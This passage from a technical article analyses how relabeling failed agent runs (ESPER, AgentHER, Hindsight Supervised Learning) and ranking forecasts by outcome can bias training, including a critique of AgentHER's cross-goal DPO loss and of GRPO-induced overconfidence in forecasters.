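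Yang and colleagues point out two gaps in ESPER. It penalises clusters that reveal the next state but not those that reveal the next reward, so the clusters can still reflect luck that affects only the reward. Two clusters with very different behaviour can also have the same average return, so asking for that return produces a mixture of the two behaviours. Their method replaces the return with a learned summary of the rest of the run. Training penalises the summary for containing information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and action already give. To choose an action, the method samples many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. It did significantly better than the Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

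Both methods need the failed runs. If a developer deletes the losing gambles before training, the small gamble's average rises from −2.5 to 1, and the gamble looks as good as the safe action.

### How relabeled imitation mixes up tasks

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) identifies a separate fault in methods that learn several tasks at once. These methods imitate each relabeled run as an example of its new task, even though the run may come from an attempt at a different one.

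One of their examples has an action X that completes task B in 30% of attempts and an action Y that completes it in 40%. Task A can be completed only with X. (A third task and action don't matter here.) Suppose the agent starts with the best policy for each task and makes 100 attempts at each. The attempts at A all use X, and about 30 complete B by accident. The attempts at B all use Y, and about 40 succeed. The relabeled data for B then contain 30 examples of X and 40 of Y, so the new policy for B uses Y only 57% of the time. If the agent collects new runs and repeats the process, this share falls to 35%, then 22%, and eventually towards zero, which leaves the agent using the worse action for B.

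Eysenbach and colleagues split each round into two steps:

$$\beta(a\mid s)=\sum_e p(e\mid s)\,\beta(a\mid s,e)\qquad\text{then}\qquad \pi(a\mid s,e)\propto Q(s,a,e)\,\beta(a\mid s)$$

The first step averages the policies for all tasks $e$, weighted by how often the agent is attempting each task in state $s$. The second favours actions with a higher value $Q$, here the chance of completing the task. In the example, averaging turns a policy that always uses Y into an even split, and the second step raises Y to only 57%. The success rates are correct and the second step moves the policy in the right direction, but it starts from the even split instead of the original policy.

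In another example, with two equally common tasks and a continuous range of actions, one round of relabeled imitation lowers returns by 13%. Eysenbach and colleagues use this example to prove that the method can make an agent perform worse than it did before training, and that further rounds can make it worse still. But averaging across tasks can help when the tasks need similar actions, because it combines more data, and it has no effect when the tasks take the agent through different states.

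Their correction trains a second network, $\pi_N$, to imitate all the runs without knowing the task. For each action, they divide its probability under the relabeled imitation policy $\pi$ for the task by its probability under $\pi_N$. The new policy multiplies the agent's previous probabilities for that task by these ratios and rescales the results to add up to one.

For task B, the ratio is 43/50 for X and 57/50 for Y, in proportion to their success rates of 30% and 40%. The agent's previous policy for B always used Y, so applying the ratio leaves that policy unchanged.

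Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that a version of this method converges to a near-optimal policy. The proof assumes a finite number of states, actions and tasks, and perfect learning in every round. It also requires a filter that allows a run to be used as training data for another task only if that task's policy would have produced the run with nearly the same probability. If the ratio of the two probabilities can differ from 1 by at most $\epsilon$, the final policy's return falls short of the optimum by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is again the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is 19,800$\epsilon$. Since returns in the proof lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00005.

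The main experiments left out the filter, so the proof doesn't cover them. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved the median result by only 3%. The improvement was 149% when the data came from a policy that deliberately chose a poor action 95% of the time, and 62% when the choice of goals was skewed. So the correction seems worth using mainly when the data are uneven.

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, describe the same kind of imitation through the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Hindsight imitation minimises

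$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\mu(s,a,g)\,\|\,p(g)\,\rho_\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s,g)\big)$$

where $p_\mu$ is how often each state, action and relabeled goal occur together in the data. The goal frequencies $p(g)$ and state frequencies $\rho_\mu(s)$ don't depend on the policy $\pi$, so training can only adjust its actions. The best match copies the recorded actions for each goal, including detours.

Adding this imitation to HER lowered the average success rate over five simulated tasks from 59% to 53%. When Zhang and Stadie imitated only the actions that brought the agent closer to the goal according to its own value estimates, the average rose to 67%. However, those estimates also come from relabeled runs, so in a stochastic environment they could have the same bias as HER.

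### Keeping only the successful runs of language agents

Chance causes the failure in the gambling environment, but averaging can do harm even in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent is looking for the refund page on a website that always responds in the same way. In 100 attempts, it uses a direct link 90 times and goes through the help centre 10 times. In another 100 attempts, it looks for the warranty page through the help centre and opens the refund page by mistake 60 times. Relabeling those mistakes as successes gives 160 successful runs for the refund page, 70 of them through the help centre. A network that imitates these runs will still always find the page, as Theorem 2.1 guarantees for a deterministic environment, but it will take the longer route through the help centre 44% of the time, up from 10%.

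A developer can avoid this by using each successful run only for the task the agent was attempting, as is usual in *rejection sampling*, where a language model makes many attempts and trains on those that pass a check. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the averaging disappears when all the data come from attempts at the one outcome that matters. The same reasoning applies to many tasks if the prompt makes clear which task is being attempted. The averaging returns if the developer relabels failed runs with new instructions.

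Luck is also less dangerous here than the gambling example suggests. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that imitating successful runs exactly never lowers the success rate, even in a stochastic environment. Some lucky runs get into the data, but an action that succeeds more often still has a larger share of its runs included. The proof requires a yes-or-no measure of success, and the developer must care only about how often the agent succeeds.

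Under those conditions, the likely disappointment is that training changes very little. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time, another succeeds 50.5% of the time, and the agent picks each equally often. Imitating the successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. In a one-step task, the relative improvement is

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of success rates across actions}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2$$

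so it is small whenever luck matters much more than the choice of action. Over longer tasks, the gain from each state is at least this large.

The gain is much larger when the choice of action matters. An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time but the agent uses it in only 1% of runs, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and the agent uses it in the other 99%. The two actions produce equally many successes, so an agent that imitates the successful runs uses the good action half the time. This is far from the best policy, but the success rate rises from 2% to 50%. Collecting new runs and imitating the successes again would raise it to about 98%.

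The guarantee no longer holds if the developer keeps the runs with the highest scores. In Russo's example, one of 100 actions has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards rarely stray far from that. The others average 0.5, with rewards that are often close to 0 or 1. Keeping the runs above a fairly high threshold works well, because the best action passes it reliably. If the threshold is too high, the method selects the volatile actions and performance falls. A developer who trains a trading agent only on its most profitable runs could teach it to gamble.

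Russo describes a way to turn scores into yes-or-no labels without this problem. The developer rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and marks each run as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gambling environment, returns of −15, −6, 1 and 5 become 0, 0.45, 0.8 and 1. The large gamble counts as a success 50% of the time, the small gamble 62.5% and the safe action 80%. Imitating the successes now slowly shifts probability towards the safe action. Starting from equal probabilities, its share would reach 91% after ten rounds with new runs each time.

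Even with a suitable label, successful runs make the environment look more reliable than it is. When a language model writes an answer without tools, each token is added to the text, so the only randomness is in the model's own choices. A tool-using agent also faces servers that fail and searches that return nothing. Its successful runs contain fewer of these faults than it will meet in use, so training on them gives it less practice at recovering. Russo writes that imitating the actions "cannot re-create the luck". Exact imitation would still be safe, but a real model learns from limited data and may do badly in situations it has rarely seen.

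One way to keep unlucky attempts in the data is to train on failures too. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, studied a form of GRPO for tool-using agents. If each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts in the group, random tool faults add noise to training but don't change its average direction. This guarantee doesn't cover the common version of GRPO that also divides by the spread of rewards in the group.

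Sakib also tried to reduce the noise by giving every attempt in a group the same schedule of faults. In tests with faults, a two-billion-parameter model succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often after this training than after training with independent faults. The difference was positive in all three pairs of training runs, but the method missed Sakib's preregistered target for faster learning.

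## AgentHER, where failed agent runs are given new goals

*AgentHER*, released in March 2026, applies HER's idea to language agents and has a language model write the new goals. It uses two benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. ToolBench has over 16,000 tasks in which the agent calls online services.

### From a failed search to a new request

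One example starts with a request for copper wire suppliers that charge less than $5 per kilogram and have a minimum order below 100 kg. The agent searches the web and finds these offers:

| Supplier | Price per kg | Minimum order |
|---|---|---|
| MetalWorks | $6.20 | 50 kg |
| WireWorld | $5.80 | 200 kg |
| CopperDirect | $4.90 | 500 kg |
| MicroMetals | $5.30 | 10 kg |

No supplier meets both conditions. Only CopperDirect is cheap enough, so the agent runs a second search to see whether that supplier accepts small orders. It doesn't, and the agent reports MicroMetals as the best option, which counts as a failed run.

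AgentHER processes failed runs in four stages:

1. Classify the failure and give the run a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher for smaller mistakes. Discard runs that contain nothing useful or have a weight below 0.3, such as those with invented observations. The copper run violated a constraint and gets 0.85.
2. List what the run achieved, using only facts that appear in its observations.
3. Have a language model write a natural request that the run fulfils, and score its confidence in the match. If the score is at least 0.5, a second model call checks the match. This stage makes up to three attempts.
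4. Save the run and its new goal as training data.

The new request for the copper run is to compare suppliers by price and minimum order, then give the name and price of the one with the lowest minimum order. The two confidence scores are 0.87 and 0.91.

If no attempt passes both checks, AgentHER can fall back on a goal that the first model call scored between 0.4 and 0.5. As the pseudocode is written, the second judge never evaluates that goal. This loophole doesn't apply to goals that scored high on the first call but were rejected by the second judge.

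### One run as both winner and loser

The fourth stage produces two kinds of training data. One is an ordinary example for imitation, with the new goal as the user's message and the run as the response. The other is a preference pair in which the same run appears twice. It is the preferred response under the new goal and the rejected response under the original goal. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[w\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid\hat g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid\hat g)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid g)}$$

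where $\tau$ is the run, $\hat g$ the new goal, $g$ the original goal and $w$ the weight from the first stage. AgentHER sets $\beta$ to 0.1. In ordinary DPO, the two fractions contain different responses to one prompt. Here they contain one response to two prompts.

*AgentHER* acknowledges this inversion and justifies the loss by following the DPO derivation with goals in place of responses. But that derivation works only because $Z$ cancels when both responses share a prompt. Written out in full, the reward is

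$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Comparing one run under two goals gives the difference

$$r(\hat g,\tau)-r(g,\tau)=\beta m+\beta\log\frac{Z(\hat g)}{Z(g)}$$

and the last term remains. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) points out the same restriction, that DPO's loss is strictly defined only for responses to the same prompt. AgentHER's loss leaves the extra term out.

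### The missing term measures how easy each goal is

$Z$ depends on how well the reference policy already does at a goal. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, and the reference policy succeeds with probability $p$. Then $Z=1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, this ranges from 1 for an impossible goal to about 22,000 for a goal the policy always achieves.

If a pair has an impossible original goal and a new goal that the reference policy always achieves, every run fails at the original goal and succeeds at the new one. There is then no reason to prefer one run over another under either goal, so the best policy for both is the unchanged reference policy. The run's reward is still higher by 1 under the new goal, and the $Z$ term accounts for all of that difference.

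Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that the new goal wins 73% of comparisons. AgentHER's loss has no $Z$ term, so matching this win rate requires $\beta m = 1$ and therefore $m = 10$. That multiplies the run's probability under the new goal, relative to its probability under the original, by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The correct factor is 1. In AgentHER's actual data, the new goal wins every time, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

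If the reference policy achieves the new goal half the time, the best policy is twice as likely as the reference to produce the run when given the new goal, and just as likely to produce it when given the impossible goal.

Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every reward under one prompt changes neither the preferences among its responses nor the best policy. A developer could add 5 to all rewards under the original goal, which would reverse AgentHER's comparison without changing what the agent should do. Comparing rewards across goals therefore can't show which run is better for either goal, unless both goals' rewards use a fixed scale, such as success and failure.

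Researchers who train models to describe images have taken the same shortcut. They pair one answer with two images and prefer the image that the answer describes correctly. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the training steps with and without the missing term. The term affects the step's weight but not its direction. If $u = \beta m$ and $c$ is the missing term, the weight is $\sigma(-(u+c))$ when the loss includes the term and $\sigma(-u)$ when it doesn't.

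At the start of training, $u$ is 0. In the example with one impossible goal and one that is certain to be met, $c$ is 1, so the first step should have a weight of 0.27 but gets 0.5. Pairs with a much easier new goal therefore have too much influence on training. The error may be tolerable in practice, but the severity weight $w$ doesn't correct it, because $w$ measures the agent's mistakes, not the difficulty of the two goals.

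### Learning which goal a run belongs to

The margin $m$ is still meaningful because, by Bayes' rule, the ratio $\pi_\theta(\tau\mid\hat g)/\pi_\theta(\tau\mid g)$ determines how strongly the run is evidence for $\hat g$ over $g$. Training the policy to raise this ratio is somewhat like training a classifier to guess from a finished run which goal the agent had.

This can be useful because an agent that ignores its instructions would behave the same way under both goals, and the loss pushes it to behave differently under each. The image pairs have a similar purpose, since vision-language models often neglect the picture and answer from what is usual in text. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) also shows that it can make sense to collect preferences across prompts. In that study, people judged which of two responses better answered its own instruction.

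However, the margin can grow without the run becoming more likely under the new goal. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that in ordinary DPO both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. The lost probability then goes to other responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, at probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the training data contain only the preference for B over A, the training loss doesn't prevent probability from moving to C, which nobody rated.

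The risk is greater in AgentHER because its pair has no preferred response to the original goal. Training makes the failed run less likely under that goal without showing the agent what to do instead. For the copper request, the agent could switch to reporting that no supplier qualifies, or it could invent a supplier that charges $4.80. Both changes reduce the loss equally if they lower the failed run's probability by the same amount. Imitating the relabeled run helps keep that run likely under the new goal, but doesn't guide the agent under the original one.

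Liu and colleagues fix the image version by comparing two answers under each image. The first answer is preferred with its own image and the second with the other, and $Z$ cancels in both comparisons. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, show the model both images and tell it which one to answer about, then compare two answers to that instruction. Both methods had the best overall results in their papers' tests on five benchmarks. Each also changed other parts of training, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from removing the $Z$ problem.

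A similar repair for AgentHER would need a second run. For the copper request, this run could make the same two searches and then report that no supplier meets both conditions. It would be the preferred response under the original goal. Because the searches would appear in both responses to the same prompt, their probabilities would cancel and training would change only the final report. In AgentHER's own pair they don't cancel, and the loss lowers the probability of every step under the original goal.

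Another option is to estimate the missing term. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that methods that train on single responses must learn this term explicitly, because they have no second response to cancel it.

### Sensible steps on the rejected side

In the second copper search, the agent checked whether CopperDirect takes small orders. Under the original goal, this was the most useful thing it could do, since no other supplier was cheap enough. Under the new goal it was a waste of time, because the first search had already shown that MicroMetals had the lowest minimum order. AgentHER therefore trains the agent to make this check less often under the original goal, where it helps, and more often under the new goal, where it doesn't.

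The rejected label is partly justified, because the agent's summary names MicroMetals as the best option without telling the user, who asked for wire under $5, that nobody offers it on those terms. But the label covers the whole run, including the searches that a better answer would also need.

A later version of *AgentHER* includes an example with the same problem, a restaurant search in Hangzhou. No restaurant met the user's request, so a reasonable search failed. Relabeling drops the impossible conditions from the goal, so the search counts as a success for the new goal but remains the rejected response for the original request. Neither half of the pair shows the agent how to tell a user that no restaurant meets the request.

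The later version's GitLab example has a different fault. The run lists 11 issues, finds that 8 are recent and reports that none are stale, without accounting for the other three. If every issue is either recent or stale, those three are stale and the answer is wrong. If there is a category in between, the agent needs to show that they belong to it. The run therefore doesn't fulfil a goal that asks whether any issues are stale, yet AgentHER presents it as a successful relabeling.

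The copper example also has a small gap, since the printed record mentions five suppliers but lists only four. Both judges passed the run, even though the fifth supplier could have a lower minimum order than MicroMetals.

### Results on held-out tasks

The first version of *AgentHER* collected failures and tested the trained models on the same 812 WebArena tasks. It reset the websites before testing, but acknowledged that the models could have learned the layout of those particular pages. The later version tests on 200 tasks that it kept out of training:

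| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random new goals | 20.4% |
| AgentHER without the preference loss | 24.0% |
| Full AgentHER | 26.5% |

The full method beats training on successes by 8.7 percentage points, close to the 8.9 points a seven-billion-parameter model gained in the first version. So overlap between training and test tasks doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In the first version, this model also improved from 61.2% to 72.9% on ToolBench, which has separate training and test tasks.

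Adding failed runs with random goals still beats training on successes alone by 2.6 points, or 30% of the full gain. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on more agent runs, whatever their goals. Matching the goal to the run matters more, accounting for the other 6.1 points.

The evidence for the unusual preference pair is weaker. The pair adds 2.5 points, or five tasks out of 200, and a success rate near 25% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about three points. Repeating the training doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the tasks stay the same. The first version found a similar gain of 2.4 points on its larger but overlapping set of tasks, so the effect may well be real. To show whether the missing term matters, the pair would have to be compared with an ordinary DPO pair, in which two runs attempt the same goal, and neither version does this.

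The later version also gives a success rate of 8.2% as a deterministic result, which is hard to explain because 8.2% of 200 tasks is 16.4 tasks.

In the later version, the confidence filter reduces the share of accepted labels that are wrong from about 15% to 2.9%. In the first version, removing the filter lowered the success rate from 27.8% to 23.7%, a larger drop than removing the preference pairs caused.

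The gains shrink when developers repeat the process. In the first version, one round of AgentHER reached 27.8%. Collecting 2,500 new failures from the trained model and retraining raised this to 29.4%, and another 2,000 failures raised it to 29.9%. The share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell from 73% to 70% and then 68%. The paper attributes this to better agents failing in ways that are harder to relabel. All the models in the first version's main tests date from 2024, so current agents may gain less.

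### What the judges check

AgentHER's judges decide whether the run fits its new goal. The second judge's instructions are to accept a goal only if the observations clearly support every claim in it. Three doctoral students also read 200 relabeled runs and decided whether each was a correct and complete demonstration of the new goal. They didn't see the original request or the reason for the failure.

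In the first version, the raters approved 127 of the 130 runs that had passed both judges. That version's noise rate of 2.3% is therefore based on only three errors, which are too few for a precise estimate.

Neither the judges nor the raters had to assess whether the agent acted sensibly given what it knew at the time. Suppose an agent opens only one supplier's page, chosen at random, and happens to find a bargain on wire. If the new goal is to find wire at that price, the run meets it. A careful run that compares ten suppliers and finds the same offer meets it equally well. The judges also can't see the runs that opened a random page and found nothing, because AgentHER gives those runs other goals or discards them.

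*AgentHER* offers a proof that its data are unbiased if the judge is perfect. It argues that an ideal policy could have produced every accepted run for its new goal with nonzero probability. This doesn't rule out the bias in HER, which comes from how often successes appear in the data. Every random jump in Blier and Ollivier's example reached its relabeled goal, so a perfect judge would accept all of them. WebArena's websites reset, which probably limits this bias.

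Relabeling is more reliable when a program can check the new goal and the same steps always give the same result. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies it to arithmetic problems with a target number. If a model should reach 24 but its calculation gives 23, for example, the method changes the target in the prompt to 23. The relabeled solution is correct, though it may still be a clumsy way to reach 23.

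### Hindsight Supervised Learning

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses clumsy runs with a method called Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL). HSL also has a language model relabel an agent's runs, but the model looks for every goal the agent achieved along the way, including in successful runs. Each example ends at the step where the agent first achieved the goal. HSL keeps only the 100 most recent examples, so the data reflect the agent's current behaviour.

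HSL only trains the model to imitate the relabeled runs. When Li and colleagues add DPO afterwards, each pair contains an expert's run and a failed attempt at the same task, so the $Z$ term cancels.

The first remedy for clumsy runs is masking. The relabeling model marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal, and training ignores the irrelevant ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid\tau_{t-1},o_t,\hat g)$$

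Here $T$ is the number of actions, $a_t$ is an action, $\tau_{t-1}$ is the run so far and $o_t$ is the latest observation. The label $z_t$ is 1 for a relevant action and 0 otherwise. The agent still sees the irrelevant actions in the history, but doesn't learn to repeat them. In the copper run, masking could exclude the second search from what the agent learns for the new goal.

The other remedy changes how often training uses each run. A run with $n$ relevant actions out of $T$ gets the weight

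$$\left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha}n$$

with $\alpha=0.8$. The fraction favours efficient runs, and the second $n$ favours goals that need more steps. A run with six relevant actions and no others has a weight of 6. If it also contains 24 irrelevant actions, the weight falls to about 1.7, slightly less than the weight of 2 for an efficient run with two actions.

Li and colleagues tested HSL on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cooling a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In rooms that weren't in the training data, the success rate rose from 76% with expert demonstrations alone to 96% with HSL, averaged over three training runs. The improvement was smaller on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the score rose from 62.6 to 66.5. Each shopping run can achieve only one goal, so there is less to relabel.

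Masking was essential when expert data were scarce. With 800 demonstrations, the success rate in new rooms was 55.2% without relabeling and 83.6% with HSL. Removing masking from HSL lowered the rate to 58.2%, while removing the weights lowered it only to 80.0%. Li and colleagues think masking matters so much here because a weak agent often walks back and forth between the same places.

They also tried relabeling only failed runs, each with the last goal it achieved, which is close to what AgentHER does. With the full set of demonstrations, this reached 70.2% in new rooms, below the 78.4% from demonstrations alone. AgentHER's results on web tasks were much better, so this result may not hold for relabeling failures in general, but it suggests that a developer who already has a capable agent should also look for useful goals in its successful runs.

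Both remedies rely on a model that is given the run's outcome, so they could discourage searching. Suppose two agents look for a mug by opening cabinets in order. One finds it in the first cabinet and finishes in four actions. The other opens four empty cabinets first and needs eight. If the relabeling model marks the empty cabinets as irrelevant, the first run gets a weight of 4 and the second about 2.3, although both agents followed the same plan. Training would also skip the second agent's decision to keep looking.

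Li and colleagues partly guard against this by telling the model that some goals require exploration at the start, but they don't test how well it follows that instruction. They acknowledge that a yes-or-no label is crude, since an action can be relevant and still be a poor choice.

### Drift towards easier goals

Relabeling can only produce goals that the agent has already achieved, and those tend to be easy. In ALFWorld, putting one object somewhere is a step towards putting two objects there. The original demonstrations contain similar numbers of the two tasks, but HSL's relabeled data contain about twice as many one-object tasks as two-object tasks, even with weights that favour longer tasks. Examining an object under a lamp is rare in the original data and makes up less than 5% of the relabeled data, because the agent seldom does it by accident.

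The agent's results reflected its training data. With 800 demonstrations, it always succeeded at placing one object, did notably worse at placing two, and succeeded at examining objects only 55% of the time. HSL limits the drift by giving relabeled runs a weight of 0.3 in the loss and expert demonstrations a weight of 0.7. Li and colleagues say the demonstrations are still necessary for stable training.

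*AgentHER* reports that relabeling broadens its data, because the new goals cover 14 of 18 groups of similar tasks, while the successful runs cover 11. This measures the variety of the goals, not their difficulty. The relabeling model is told to match the original goal's complexity, but in the copper and Hangzhou examples it removed the conditions that made the request hard. AgentHER also drops the failures it can't relabel, which may be the most informative about what the agent can't yet do.

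Relabeled goals can also be useless or harmful. If an agent deletes a project by mistake, relabeling can turn that run into a correct demonstration of deleting the project. Li and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks treat all goals as equally valuable and safe. They suggest scoring a new goal's usefulness by comparing it with the user's instruction, and using a separate model to filter out malicious goals.

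## Forecasting models trained on pairs ranked by what happened

Ranking two attempts by their outcomes keeps the original task, so it avoids the drift towards easy or useless goals. It has a different problem with forecasts, because a good forecast of an uncertain event is a probability such as 60%, and whether or not the event happens, the result doesn't show that 60% was right.

AI now forecasts about as well as the best people. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026 (AFP, "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future", October 2026). "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The training experiments below used weaker models.

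### Two forecasts for each question

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Their questions came from Polymarket, where people bet on yes-or-no events. The February 2025 experiment had four steps:

1. Give the model a question and summaries of up to ten news articles, and have it reason its way to a probability.
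2. Run it again, up to four times, until it gives a different probability. Drop the question if it never does. This left 9,427 questions with two forecasts each.
3. Once the outcome is known, measure each forecast's distance from it, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The closer forecast becomes the preferred response.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1, for four or five passes over the data.

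If the event didn't happen, for example, a response that ends with a forecast of 4% ranks above one that ends with 8%. Turtel and colleagues also trained a control version of each model on the same pairs with random labels. Any benefit from reading the news summaries in training should appear in the control too.

### Why the bolder forecast keeps winning

Suppose the model sees many questions that look alike to it, and 60% of the events happen. The higher of two forecasts is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so it wins 60% of the pairs. This is true whether the two forecasts are 55% and 60% or 60% and 100%. A forecast of 100% therefore beats every lower forecast 60% of the time, so training on these labels doesn't reward the model for stopping at 60%.

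With only two possible forecasts, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply the odds of giving the higher one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If fewer than half of the events happen, the lower forecast is preferred in most pairs and training pushes forecasts towards zero.

The averages show the same flaw. Let $p$ be the true probability, $f$ the forecast and $o$ the outcome. Then

$$\mathbb{E}|f-o|=p+(1-2p)f,\qquad \mathbb{E}(f-o)^2=p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

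The expected distance is a straight line in $f$, so its lowest point is always at 0 or 1 unless $p$ is exactly one half. The expected squared error is lowest at $f=p$. For $p=0.6$:

| Forecast | Expected distance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared error over many questions, and lower is better. Turtel and colleagues point out that it mitigates overconfidence by penalising large misses more heavily. That is true of their test, but the heavier penalty can't help when ranking pairs for training. Squaring the two forecasts' distances from the outcome doesn't change which is smaller, so ranking by squared error would give each pair the same label as ranking by distance.

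The labels don't record the size of each win or loss, as with the gamble that wins nine comparisons in ten. The squared error of a 1.0 forecast is 0.16 lower than that of a 0.6 forecast when the event happens, and 0.64 higher when it doesn't.

### What happened to accuracy

The test used 2,300 questions that resolved at least ten days after the last training question.

| Model | Brier score | Squared error below 0.05 | Squared error above 0.5 |
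|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, untrained | 0.212 | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| Random labels | 0.212 | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Outcome labels | 0.197 | 32.8% | 8.5% |
| Phi-4 14B, untrained | 0.221 | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Random labels | 0.214 | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| Outcome labels | 0.200 | 35.7% | 8.9% |

Both models ended up about as accurate as the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. Versions trained with random labels did clearly worse, so the models learned something from the outcomes.

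A squared error below 0.05 means the model assigned a probability of at least 78% to the actual outcome, and one above 0.5 means it assigned less than 30%. Training made both kinds of error more common, as expected from the flaw in the ranking.

Training with this flaw can also improve a model's Brier score. Suppose a model forecasts 80% when the true probability is 97%. Raising the forecast to 100% overshoots, but still cuts the expected squared error from 0.058 to 0.030. If most questions are nearly settled and the untrained model is underconfident about them, pushing every forecast towards 0% or 100% improves the average score, even though it makes the forecasts on open questions worse.

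These results still don't prove that the trained models are overconfident. A model that has learned to read the news better will also give bolder forecasts, and even a well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% is badly wrong one time in ten. For the DeepSeek model, the share of very accurate forecasts rose by 9.6 percentage points and the share of very bad ones by 1.0. Well-calibrated forecasts near 90% would produce about this ratio, but if the new bold forecasts were near 99%, they were overconfident. The paper doesn't report calibration data, which would settle the question.

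*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, compared DPO with three reinforcement learning methods on 10,000 Polymarket questions. It measured calibration with expected calibration error, which sorts the forecasts into ten groups and averages the gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. ReMax, a method that compares each reward with an estimate of the expected reward, had the best accuracy (a Brier score of 0.199) and the best calibration (a calibration error of 0.067). DPO was less well calibrated than ReMax, as the derivation suggests, but this measure doesn't show whether the forecasts were overconfident or underconfident.

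The follow-up also found that models memorised the answer when they saw a question again after training on its outcome, so its reinforcement learning runs used each question only once, in chronological order. The February models trained on their pairs four or five times, so some of the boldness in their forecasts could come from memorised answers.

### Scores that reward the true probability

The direct correction is to train on the score instead of the ranking. A scoring rule is *proper* if the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Squared error and the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) are strictly proper, but the distance between the forecast and the outcome is not.

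A single outcome is still misleading under a proper scoring rule. If an event with a 60% chance happens, a forecast of 100% gets the highest reward for that question. But over many such questions, the large penalties when the event doesn't happen outweigh the small gains when it does, so a forecast of 60% gets the highest average reward. Luck averages out here because the size of each miss stays in the data.

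It stays there only if the training algorithm leaves it alone. Standard GRPO doesn't, because it divides each attempt's difference from the group's average reward by the spread of rewards in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $A_i$ determines how strongly training reinforces it, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division makes forecasting models severely overconfident.

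A group of two forecasts shows why. Suppose the true probability is 70%, the model says 70% in one attempt and 90% in the other, and the reward is the negative squared error. The table follows the 90% forecast:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| After dividing by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

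In a group of two, the division turns a proper score back into a preference label, because every win counts as +1 and every loss as −1. Training then makes the 90% forecast more likely, whereas without the division it would correctly make that forecast less likely.

Larger groups keep some information about size, since the rewards within a group stay in proportion. But the bias remains, because all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average reinforcement of a forecast $f$ is approximately

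$$\frac{p\,(r(f,1)-\mu_1)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon}+\frac{(1-p)\,(r(f,0)-\mu_0)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

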